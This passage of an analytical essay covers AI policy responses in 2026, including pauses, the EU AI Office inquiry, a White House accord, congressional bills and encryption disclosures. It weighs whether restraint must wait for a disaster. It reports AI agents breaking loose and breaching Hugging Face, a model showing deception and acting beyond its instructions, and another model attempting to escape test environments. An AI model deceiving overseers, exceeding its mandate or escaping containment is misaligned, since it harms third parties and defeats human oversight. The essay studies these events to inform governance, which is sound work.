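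The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had another reason to pause within the same few weeks. Early tests suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be good enough at hacking to reach the level the company's own rules class as "Critical". OpenAI had already paused some work on Astra and delayed its wider release because of this ability, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much of the later pause the company would have ordered without the breach.

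The pauses did not last long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after delaying it. By late September it had again paused training of its most capable models, and a spokesperson told Mills that the company had done this before and would probably do it again. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The changes in routine may last longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containing models during research and monitoring them closely during internal use, and says that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

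None of this bound OpenAI's rivals. Altman told his staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be hard to reach. Siddiqui also lists other pressures on the company at the time, including resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. Mills reports that the Hugging Face breach and later incidents led top AI executives to call for slower development and stronger national and international regulation. The executives had not managed to agree on such restraint among themselves.

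### How governments responded to the incidents

The European Union already had a law that might apply, the AI Act, which requires companies that develop AI for the European market to follow rules on transparency and reducing risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate suspected violations and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The Commission's AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. It then sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed the requests in October and said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

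The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organization in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for these breaches. The AI Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during tests. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the law's reach in October. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

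The breaches clearly caused the Commission's inquiry, because they are its subject, but legislators had granted the powers behind it earlier, for other reasons. Similarly, governments already had a framework agreement on ozone when scientists reported the hole. A harmless warning is easier to act on when an institution already exists to receive it. European law also applies to every developer that sells in Europe, so a successful case would bind OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors too. Five months after OpenAI's disclosure, however, the Commission had only sent letters and read the answers.

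The American government had no such law. On 29 September President Trump brought industry leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and says it makes self-regulation official.

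The accord covers several rivals at once, which no single company's pause could do. But it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and no Chinese developer signed it. Franck's committee had warned that no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. A company that fears losing its lead has a similar but less serious problem relying on its rivals' signatures.

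The signers also disagreed about what the accord was for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord that the incidents produced will make a binding law seem less necessary. Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology, so the evidence had apparently not changed his general view of it.

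Congress has not passed a law either. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
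- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The drafters may have had the Hugging Face breach in mind, since it closely fits that description, but members of Congress had other reasons to want a regulator. Any of the three bills would bind all American developers if it passed. So far the bills show only that some legislators take the danger seriously.

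### Test results that stopped one release but not another

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception in tests. It had also been willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, which contributed to both the expected improvement and part of the safety problem.

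This is the clearest case of a laboratory test changing a company's decision. OpenAI cited the results as its reason for giving up a valuable product. The public learned of this model only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had already scrapped the release, so public anger about it cannot explain the decision.

But the delay had other causes besides the tests. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down, and notes that it became public a day before the White House meeting. OpenAI had also spent two months dealing with the Hugging Face breach and tightening its rules. In the spring, the executives who had brushed aside earlier warnings might have released a model with the same test results, but a real incident had probably made them more willing to believe a test.

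The decision held back one version of one model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195* newsletter, 2026). If OpenAI had fixed the faults by then, the tests served their purpose. The tests had no evident effect on how fast other companies worked.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI shelved its model. In the accompanying documentation, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had tried to escape a test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. Mills adds that, according to the company, these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping. The two companies ran different tests, so the figure does not show that Opus 5.5 was as dangerous as GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is an example of the same general kind of evidence failing to stop a release.

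No public rule sets out which response should follow which result. Physicists could agree on the energy of the New Mexico explosion from their instruments, but a rate of 1.5 percent means little unless one knows how the researchers set up the test and what the model could have done outside it. A competitor, or an official who prefers not to act, can always say that the situation was artificial. The Hugging Face breach was harder to dismiss because it happened to an outside company.

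### Dangerous abilities reported before anyone misused them

Before OpenAI disclosed the breach, the American government had already begun to act on AI models' abilities alone, without a disaster to prompt it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, and to give access only to customers the government had approved. Officials were worried about what people might do with the model.

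A more important case began privately that summer. Much of the encryption that protects messages, bank transfers and websites depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, that their models were making much faster progress on the relevant mathematics than they had expected. The companies thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so.

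The news alarmed the agency. The administration asked the companies to pause this line of research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break codes itself.

On 2 December the NSA publicly called for vulnerable encryption to be replaced faster, starting immediately, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the call. Three days later, in a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed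 to withstand quantum computers.

The two companies also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The disclosures almost certainly caused this change in timing, but the replacement was already under way because of the expected threat from quantum computers. VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

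Of all the evidence from 2026, these reports led to the fastest practical response, for much the same reasons that helped governments limit CFCs. A substitute was ready, and an organization that replaces its encryption protects its own data whatever anyone else does, so rivals don't need to trust each other. Franck's committee faced a harder problem, because a country that gave up the bomb on its own would have been less safe.

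The request to pause the research did need that sort of trust, and it achieved less. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did restrict access to the findings, tighten security around their most capable models, and promise stronger safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks. These measures limit who may use dangerous results, but not the production of more.

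The companies also withheld their methods, since publishing them could have shown others how to attack the encryption. This would have been less of a problem for the designers of a nuclear demonstration, because a witness could watch an explosion without learning how to build a bomb. Yet from the announcement alone, laboratories elsewhere now know that these weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Franck's committee had feared that a demonstration of the bomb would also give information away.

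The public had to take the danger largely on trust. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week. On Monday, 30 November, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on some of the newer standards, and independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday the NSA called for urgent upgrades, but it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts had trouble judging how serious the threat was. By Saturday an American official was assuring people that they did not need to hoard food.

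The government may have restrained AI companies more than the public knows. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone has disclosed, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, in "a secret regulatory regime". If so, evidence short of disaster has already led the government to stop products from more than one company. But while such decisions stay secret, foreign governments can't copy them or be reassured by them, and a later administration could drop the practice without having to explain why.

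### What the evidence did to opinion

Market prices were the quickest measure of how people took the news about encryption. During the week of warnings, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Investors evidently feared for encryption, though no one had stolen anything. Their trades are not evidence that they wanted limits on AI.

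Much less is known about the wider public. Eberhart's researchers interviewed Americans before and after the first Bikini test, but pollsters do not seem to have done the same for the Hugging Face breach. A poll taken only afterward could not separate the breach's effect from the effects of the new models, resignations and warnings by former employees from the same months.

The best evidence about officials is what they did. Within months of learning about the cryptographic findings in detail, the NSA asked for a pause and then warned the public. The same administration responded to the agents' break-ins with a voluntary accord. One difference may be that the cryptographic findings threatened the government's own secrets and fell within the expertise of an agency with a large technical staff. VandeHei says that the NSA is the only federal agency able to probe the strongest models for dangers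 and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Admiral Blandy, too, stopped the cleanup at Bikini only when a picture let him see the danger. These cases suggest that an official's ability to judge the evidence matters as much as how frightening the evidence is.

### A delay that no incident prompted

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse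 filters, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its capabilities research.

This delay looks much like OpenAI's pauses, but Anthropic had no new incident of its own, which makes it harder to credit OpenAI's pauses entirely to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's leaders may have needed less persuading because they already believed the danger was serious. Amodei's statement also leaves room for incidents to have influenced the decision indirectly. Claude had attacked three organizations that summer, and the later calls for a slowdown grew partly out of such incidents, so Anthropic may have acted on accumulated evidence rather than in response to a single event.

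The delay did not bind other developers, and its effect on the pace of AI may be very small. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about 7 percent of the six weeks that Anthropic gave up. This estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but it is plausible that the pause delays the danger by much less than its own length, because rivals keep working and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had the same limitation. A pause would delay the danger by close to its full length only if the other leading developers paused too, and by early December none of the evidence had led them to do so.

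## Whether restraint on AI must wait for a disaster

By December 2026, evidence of danger had stopped one AI release and delayed others, but it had not made the leading developers slow down together. Some writers on AI had expected this, because they think governments will impose serious limits only after AI has done great and visible harm.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act. He said the chief executive of one leading AI company had privately called such a disaster "the best case", because it would get governments to regulate. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the milder prediction that pauses and mandatory oversight "may become discussable only after a concrete incident reframes the risk". In this debate,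 a warning shot is an event that reveals a grave danger while most people can still act on it. It doesn't have to hurt anyone, but most writers have a disaster in mind.

Someone can expect governments to wait for a disaster and still urge them not to. Waiting makes sense as a plan only if four claims are true:

1. Restraint on nuclear weapons needed the victims of 1945.
2. Restraint on AI would come about in the same way.
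3. A disaster that humanity survives will come before one that it does not.
4. People will agree that AI caused the disaster, and will respond well.

Few people defend all four, but anyone who counts on a future disaster to bring restraint relies on something close to them.

### Warnings that hurt nobody

The claim that nuclear restraint needed victims is at best partly true. The deaths at Hiroshima affected Truman and probably helped sustain the taboo, but fear of retaliation did not depend on them.

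*Warning shots*, a post on the LessWrong forum, correctly points out that governments understood the bomb's destructive potential before they had seen an explosion. Those governments responded by building bombs. The American and Soviet disarmament proposals that the post mentions came after Hiroshima, and they failed. The post also argues that politicians will take AI more seriously than other dangers because, like a war with a rival power, it threatens their own lives. They may, but governments that fear a rival power usually arm themselves.

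A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose title also begins with *Warning shots*, says that "without a warning shot, humans tend not to act". For example, the writer had known for months that a habit was unhealthy, but changed it only after a routine blood test showed high triglycerides. The writer was not ill, so the example supports Franck's committee, which thought a convincing display of the danger would be enough. It is a much easier case, though, because it involved one person who trusted the laboratory and had no rivals to worry about.

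### How AI differs from the atomic bomb

Even if nuclear restraint had depended entirely on Hiroshima, AI differs from the bomb in ways that make the comparison unreliable.

| | Atomic bomb in 1945 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a demonstration could show | The weapon itself, at full strength | What today's model does, as a clue to later ones |
| Who could hold back | One government | Several companies in at least two countries |
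| How outsiders would learn of a violation | An explosion | Inspection, a leak or the company's own disclosure |
| What most advocates of restraint want people to give up | Using it, and ideally building it | Building it, or building it quickly |
| How a catastrophe would begin | A leader orders an attack | Someone misuses a system, or nobody intends it |

Witnesses to an explosion on an island could not have disputed that the bomb worked, though they could have argued about what it meant for war. The evidence on AI is much easier to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) had guidance from over 100 experts and covers research published before December 2025. It finds robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. The evidence for dangers that may come with future systems consists of modeling, controlled laboratory studies and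 theory. Test results don't reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and models have become better at distinguishing the two settings. People can therefore doubt alarming and reassuring results alike.

Informed people disagree widely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen (2026) reported that estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill others.

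Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, argue that present systems may never look frightening enough to prompt restraint. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Small failures may even make people less alert. *The Lemoine Effect*, another supplement, says that researchers who have seen worrying behavior in weak systems are now "inoculated against concern".

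The uncertainty of the evidence gives some support to the argument for waiting. If tests cannot establish how dangerous AI is, restraint may depend more on real harm than it did with the bomb. But the other differences between AI and the bomb suggest that real harm might not be enough to produce restraint.

In 1945 the United States alone could have kept the bomb unused everywhere for at least four years by not using it. If one AI company pauses, its rivals can continue developing AI. But restraint is easier to impose now in one respect. No authority could have bound the United States in 1945, whereas Congress could bind most of the leading AI developers with one law, though not the Chinese ones.

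A nuclear attack is also a single act that the world can see, which is why Schelling thought a convention against it could hold. Developers improve AI step by step, inside data centers. Some proposed rules therefore apply only above a certain cost or amount of computing power, which critics call a poor measure of danger. Schelling's line against using nuclear weapons was also a poor measure of danger, since it ruled out even very small ones, but it held because everyone could recognize it. A computing threshold is just as clear on paper, but outsiders cannot see a company cross it unless the law requires registration or inspection.

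The most important difference is what people want to restrain. After Hiroshima, governments refrained from using nuclear weapons but built tens of thousands of them. Many people who discuss warning shots want to stop companies from building more capable AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post, supports an immediate halt to advances in general AI. Hiroshima is a poor precedent for that, even if its victims were essential to the restraint that followed. A closer parallel would be a disaster that made one use of AI unthinkable while companies kept improving the technology.

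A taboo on use might also protect less well against AI than against nuclear weapons. It works by making leaders hesitate to order a strike, and a bomb does nothing until someone gives that order. If an AI system caused a catastrophe that nobody intended, no leader would have had the chance to hesitate. The restraint would have to come earlier, while people were deciding what to build and how to contain it.

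### Whether a survivable disaster would come first

Weak systems make mistakes, so AI will probably do some limited harm before it does anything irreversible. The argument for waiting holds only if that harm is large enough to make governments act and comes early enough for their response to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone should count on a disaster to bring about restraint. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not fail clumsily and leave people time to shut it down. A disaster with survivors would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and companies could draw whatever lesson suited them. If a terrorist used AI to create a plague, for example, companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics, or that a smarter model would not have been tricked into helping.

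This reasoning assumes that a superintelligence would be practically unbeatable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject this assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, because they expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, a disaster that serves as a useful warning is more likely but also less necessary, because people will see many partial failures and have time to learn from them.

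Timing is a problem even under less extreme assumptions. Governments took 18 years after Hiroshima to agree on the first treaty against testing nuclear weapons. According to Franzen, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Even if he is wrong by several years, a response as slow as the one after 1945 would come too late. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that a disaster could itself delay the response, because governments coping with a severe pandemic would have little attention left for AI, while developers might carry on almost as before.

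### Whether people would learn the right lesson

The same post lists what a warning shot needs to work. It has to be likely, early enough, sudden, surprising and striking. People then have to blame AI and turn against its further development, and someone has to have a workable policy ready.

A pandemic would certainly alarm people, but they might not blame AI. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19 and even of the 1918 influenza. Proving that somebody had designed a virus with AI would be harder still. The AI company might not have kept the attacker's conversations, or might prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models. AI would probably also help doctors respond, so the public might want more of it.

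COVID-19 is also evidence against the idea that enough deaths will bring prevention. It caused 15 to 35 million excess deaths, by the post's figures, yet governments have since done little to prepare for another pandemic, such as monitoring wastewater or filtering indoor air. Yudkowsky and Soares note that research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, even though a laboratory leak remained a possible cause of the pandemic. They suspect that the issue has become harder to address because it is now partisan.

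The American government announced within a day what had destroyed Hiroshima, and the bomb had worked as intended, so nobody had to find out what went wrong. An AI disaster would be more like an engineering accident, and people learn from such accidents only when investigators can explain them. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts. NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and went on to land six crews on the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies cannot trace failures this way, because they retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior is rare without learning what produced it. That may be too bleak, since investigators can at least establish what an AI agent did and which safeguards failed, even when they cannot explain why the model did it.

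Cyberattacks show that an event can get attention without killing anyone. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The attack did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers lined up for gasoline and the White House stepped in. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours drew little lasting attention outside the security community. People seem to respond more to disruption of their own daily lives than to an attack's technical sophistication.

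That attention tends to go into defense, however. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* quotes Anthropic explaining that it keeps developing models that people misuse for cyberattacks because the same abilities make them "crucial for cyber defense". The post also lists AI breaking encryption as a possible warning shot. When a mild version of that happened in 2026, the government hurried the replacement of encryption, and the companies announced no pause in their research. Impressive military uses of AI would probably make governments want more of it, much as Hiroshima made Stalin speed up his own bomb.

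People who think restraint on AI will require a disaster most often cite Chernobyl, which is a mixed precedent. The accident turned many people against nuclear power in general, though it was due in large part to one Soviet reactor design and to Soviet mismanagement. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different comparison, to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials had already wanted to. They suggest that politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. The comparison shows how much the response to a disaster depends on what powerful people already wanted. But the public later learned that the case for invading Iraq had rested on false claims, and a ban won in the same way could lose its support just as badly.

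Preparation matters for harmless warnings too. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ChatGPT as a warning shot. Seeing a computer talk convinced the writer that AI would surpass humans within the writer's lifetime. Millions of people used ChatGPT without reaching that conclusion, but the writer had spent years thinking about what such a machine would mean. Anyone who hopes to make use of a disaster would have to do similar groundwork, by explaining the danger and drafting laws, and that work could also help prevent the disaster.

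Waiting for a disaster to bring restraint on AI depends on three claims: that restraint on AI would work as nuclear restraint did, that a survivable disaster will come first, and that people will respond well to it. If each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all three are true is only about 34 percent. Waiting is therefore a poor plan even for someone fairly confident about each claim.

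### Acting before there is proof

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report recommends no particular policy, but it describes several companies that acted without waiting for conclusive evidence. In 2025 they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they took the modest step of adding safeguards before releasing them.

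The disagreement sharpened in 2024 and 2025 over how much proof a government should need. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed a bill on AI safety.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers advise them not to write down dangers because a court might later see the documents. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of those successes.

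Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence with little burden. They listed 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 at least in part, and the United States had fully adopted one.

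They also compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics, quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". They complained that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The comparison shows that people can abuse an appeal to evidence, but not that these researchers did. Smoking had already killed a great many people when the industry asked for more studies, whereas the worst harms of AI are still predictions.

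The two sides have since moved closer. In July 2025 the original group, with three more members, recommended protecting outside researchers who test models and requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices. It also favored rules that set in advance how to respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on such rules, which would have filled a gap in 2026, when companies responded differently to similar test results. The American government has a framework for evaluating the most advanced models, but the White House is not releasing it to the public, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

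The summer's break-ins show the value of compulsory reporting. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, but the company did not disclose this until the end of July. In August, they write, the public learned that what had happened was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

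Process rules make a government more likely to see a danger coming, but someone still has to decide whether to stop a project that might be harmless. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports that speakers at a technology conference in Singapore wanted systems of accountability in place before a major disaster. People who think one failure could kill everyone consider accountability insufficient and would stop development on the current evidence.

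### Resilience instead of restraint

Other researchers distrust strong limits based on speculation about future harm. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that there are no past data for estimating the chance that human-level AI would cause a catastrophe. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species.

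In their November 2026 essay with Bommasani, they take the danger more seriously than that title might suggest. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to test whether it can do AI research by itself, so that they can warn people early. But they expect very capable models to remain widely available, and they criticize those who treat slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe. They say slowing down can gain valuable time, but that resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defense and "must become central".

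Resilience has a practical advantage, since a hospital or bank can strengthen its defenses without its country's rivals doing the same. It also remains useful if the forecasts of catastrophe are wrong. But it works only for harms from which people can recover. In 1945 Franck's committee considered one form of resilience, scattering American cities, and wanted international control because that defense was nearly impossible. Whether AI calls for restraint or resilience depends partly on whether its worst dangers resemble a software flaw, which engineers can repair, or a nuclear war.

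Motivation is a problem for resilience too. Even after COVID-19 had killed millions, governments neglected cheap precautions, none of which required restraining anybody.

### Hoping for a disaster

Preferring a small disaster to a large one is not wrong in itself. If the executive whom Russell quoted believed that the likely alternative was the death of everyone, almost anything less would be better. But executives of leading AI companies are helping to create the danger. Russell says that such executives tell him privately they wish they could stop, so they may feel trapped by competition. Even so, an executive who keeps building and relies on a disaster to bring regulation is leaving strangers to suffer for rules that he or she could ask for in public.

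Sam Altman of OpenAI has defended a different way of tolerating harm. He told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*), much as societies accept some road deaths in order to have cars. That can be reasonable when the people at risk share the benefit and have some say in the rules. But it also makes a warning shot less likely to work, because people who are used to AI accidents will be slower to treat a serious one as a reason to stop.

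Yudkowsky and Soares advise against "praying for a minor catastrophe that wakes people up", mainly because it may never come or may not have the intended effect. A reply to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* tries to avoid the "moral discomfort" of such hopes by speaking of "windows of opportunity", times when the public and policymakers happen to be paying attention. The new term helps only if people also look for windows that open without deaths, because anyone who thinks only deaths can open one is still hoping for deaths. A failed test, a near miss or a researcher's resignation can open a window without hurting anyone.

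The belief that only a disaster will bring restraint can also corrupt the people who hold it. A safety researcher who held it would have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw likely to cause a limited but very public accident. Silence would sacrifice people who, like the people of Hiroshima, had not agreed to serve as a warning. It would probably also fail, since the public would blame those who had known and stop listening to them. But legislators can prepare for a disaster while doing all they can to prevent one, by drafting a law and deciding in advance who would investigate an accident. The draft will be just as useful if a near miss gets people's attention first.
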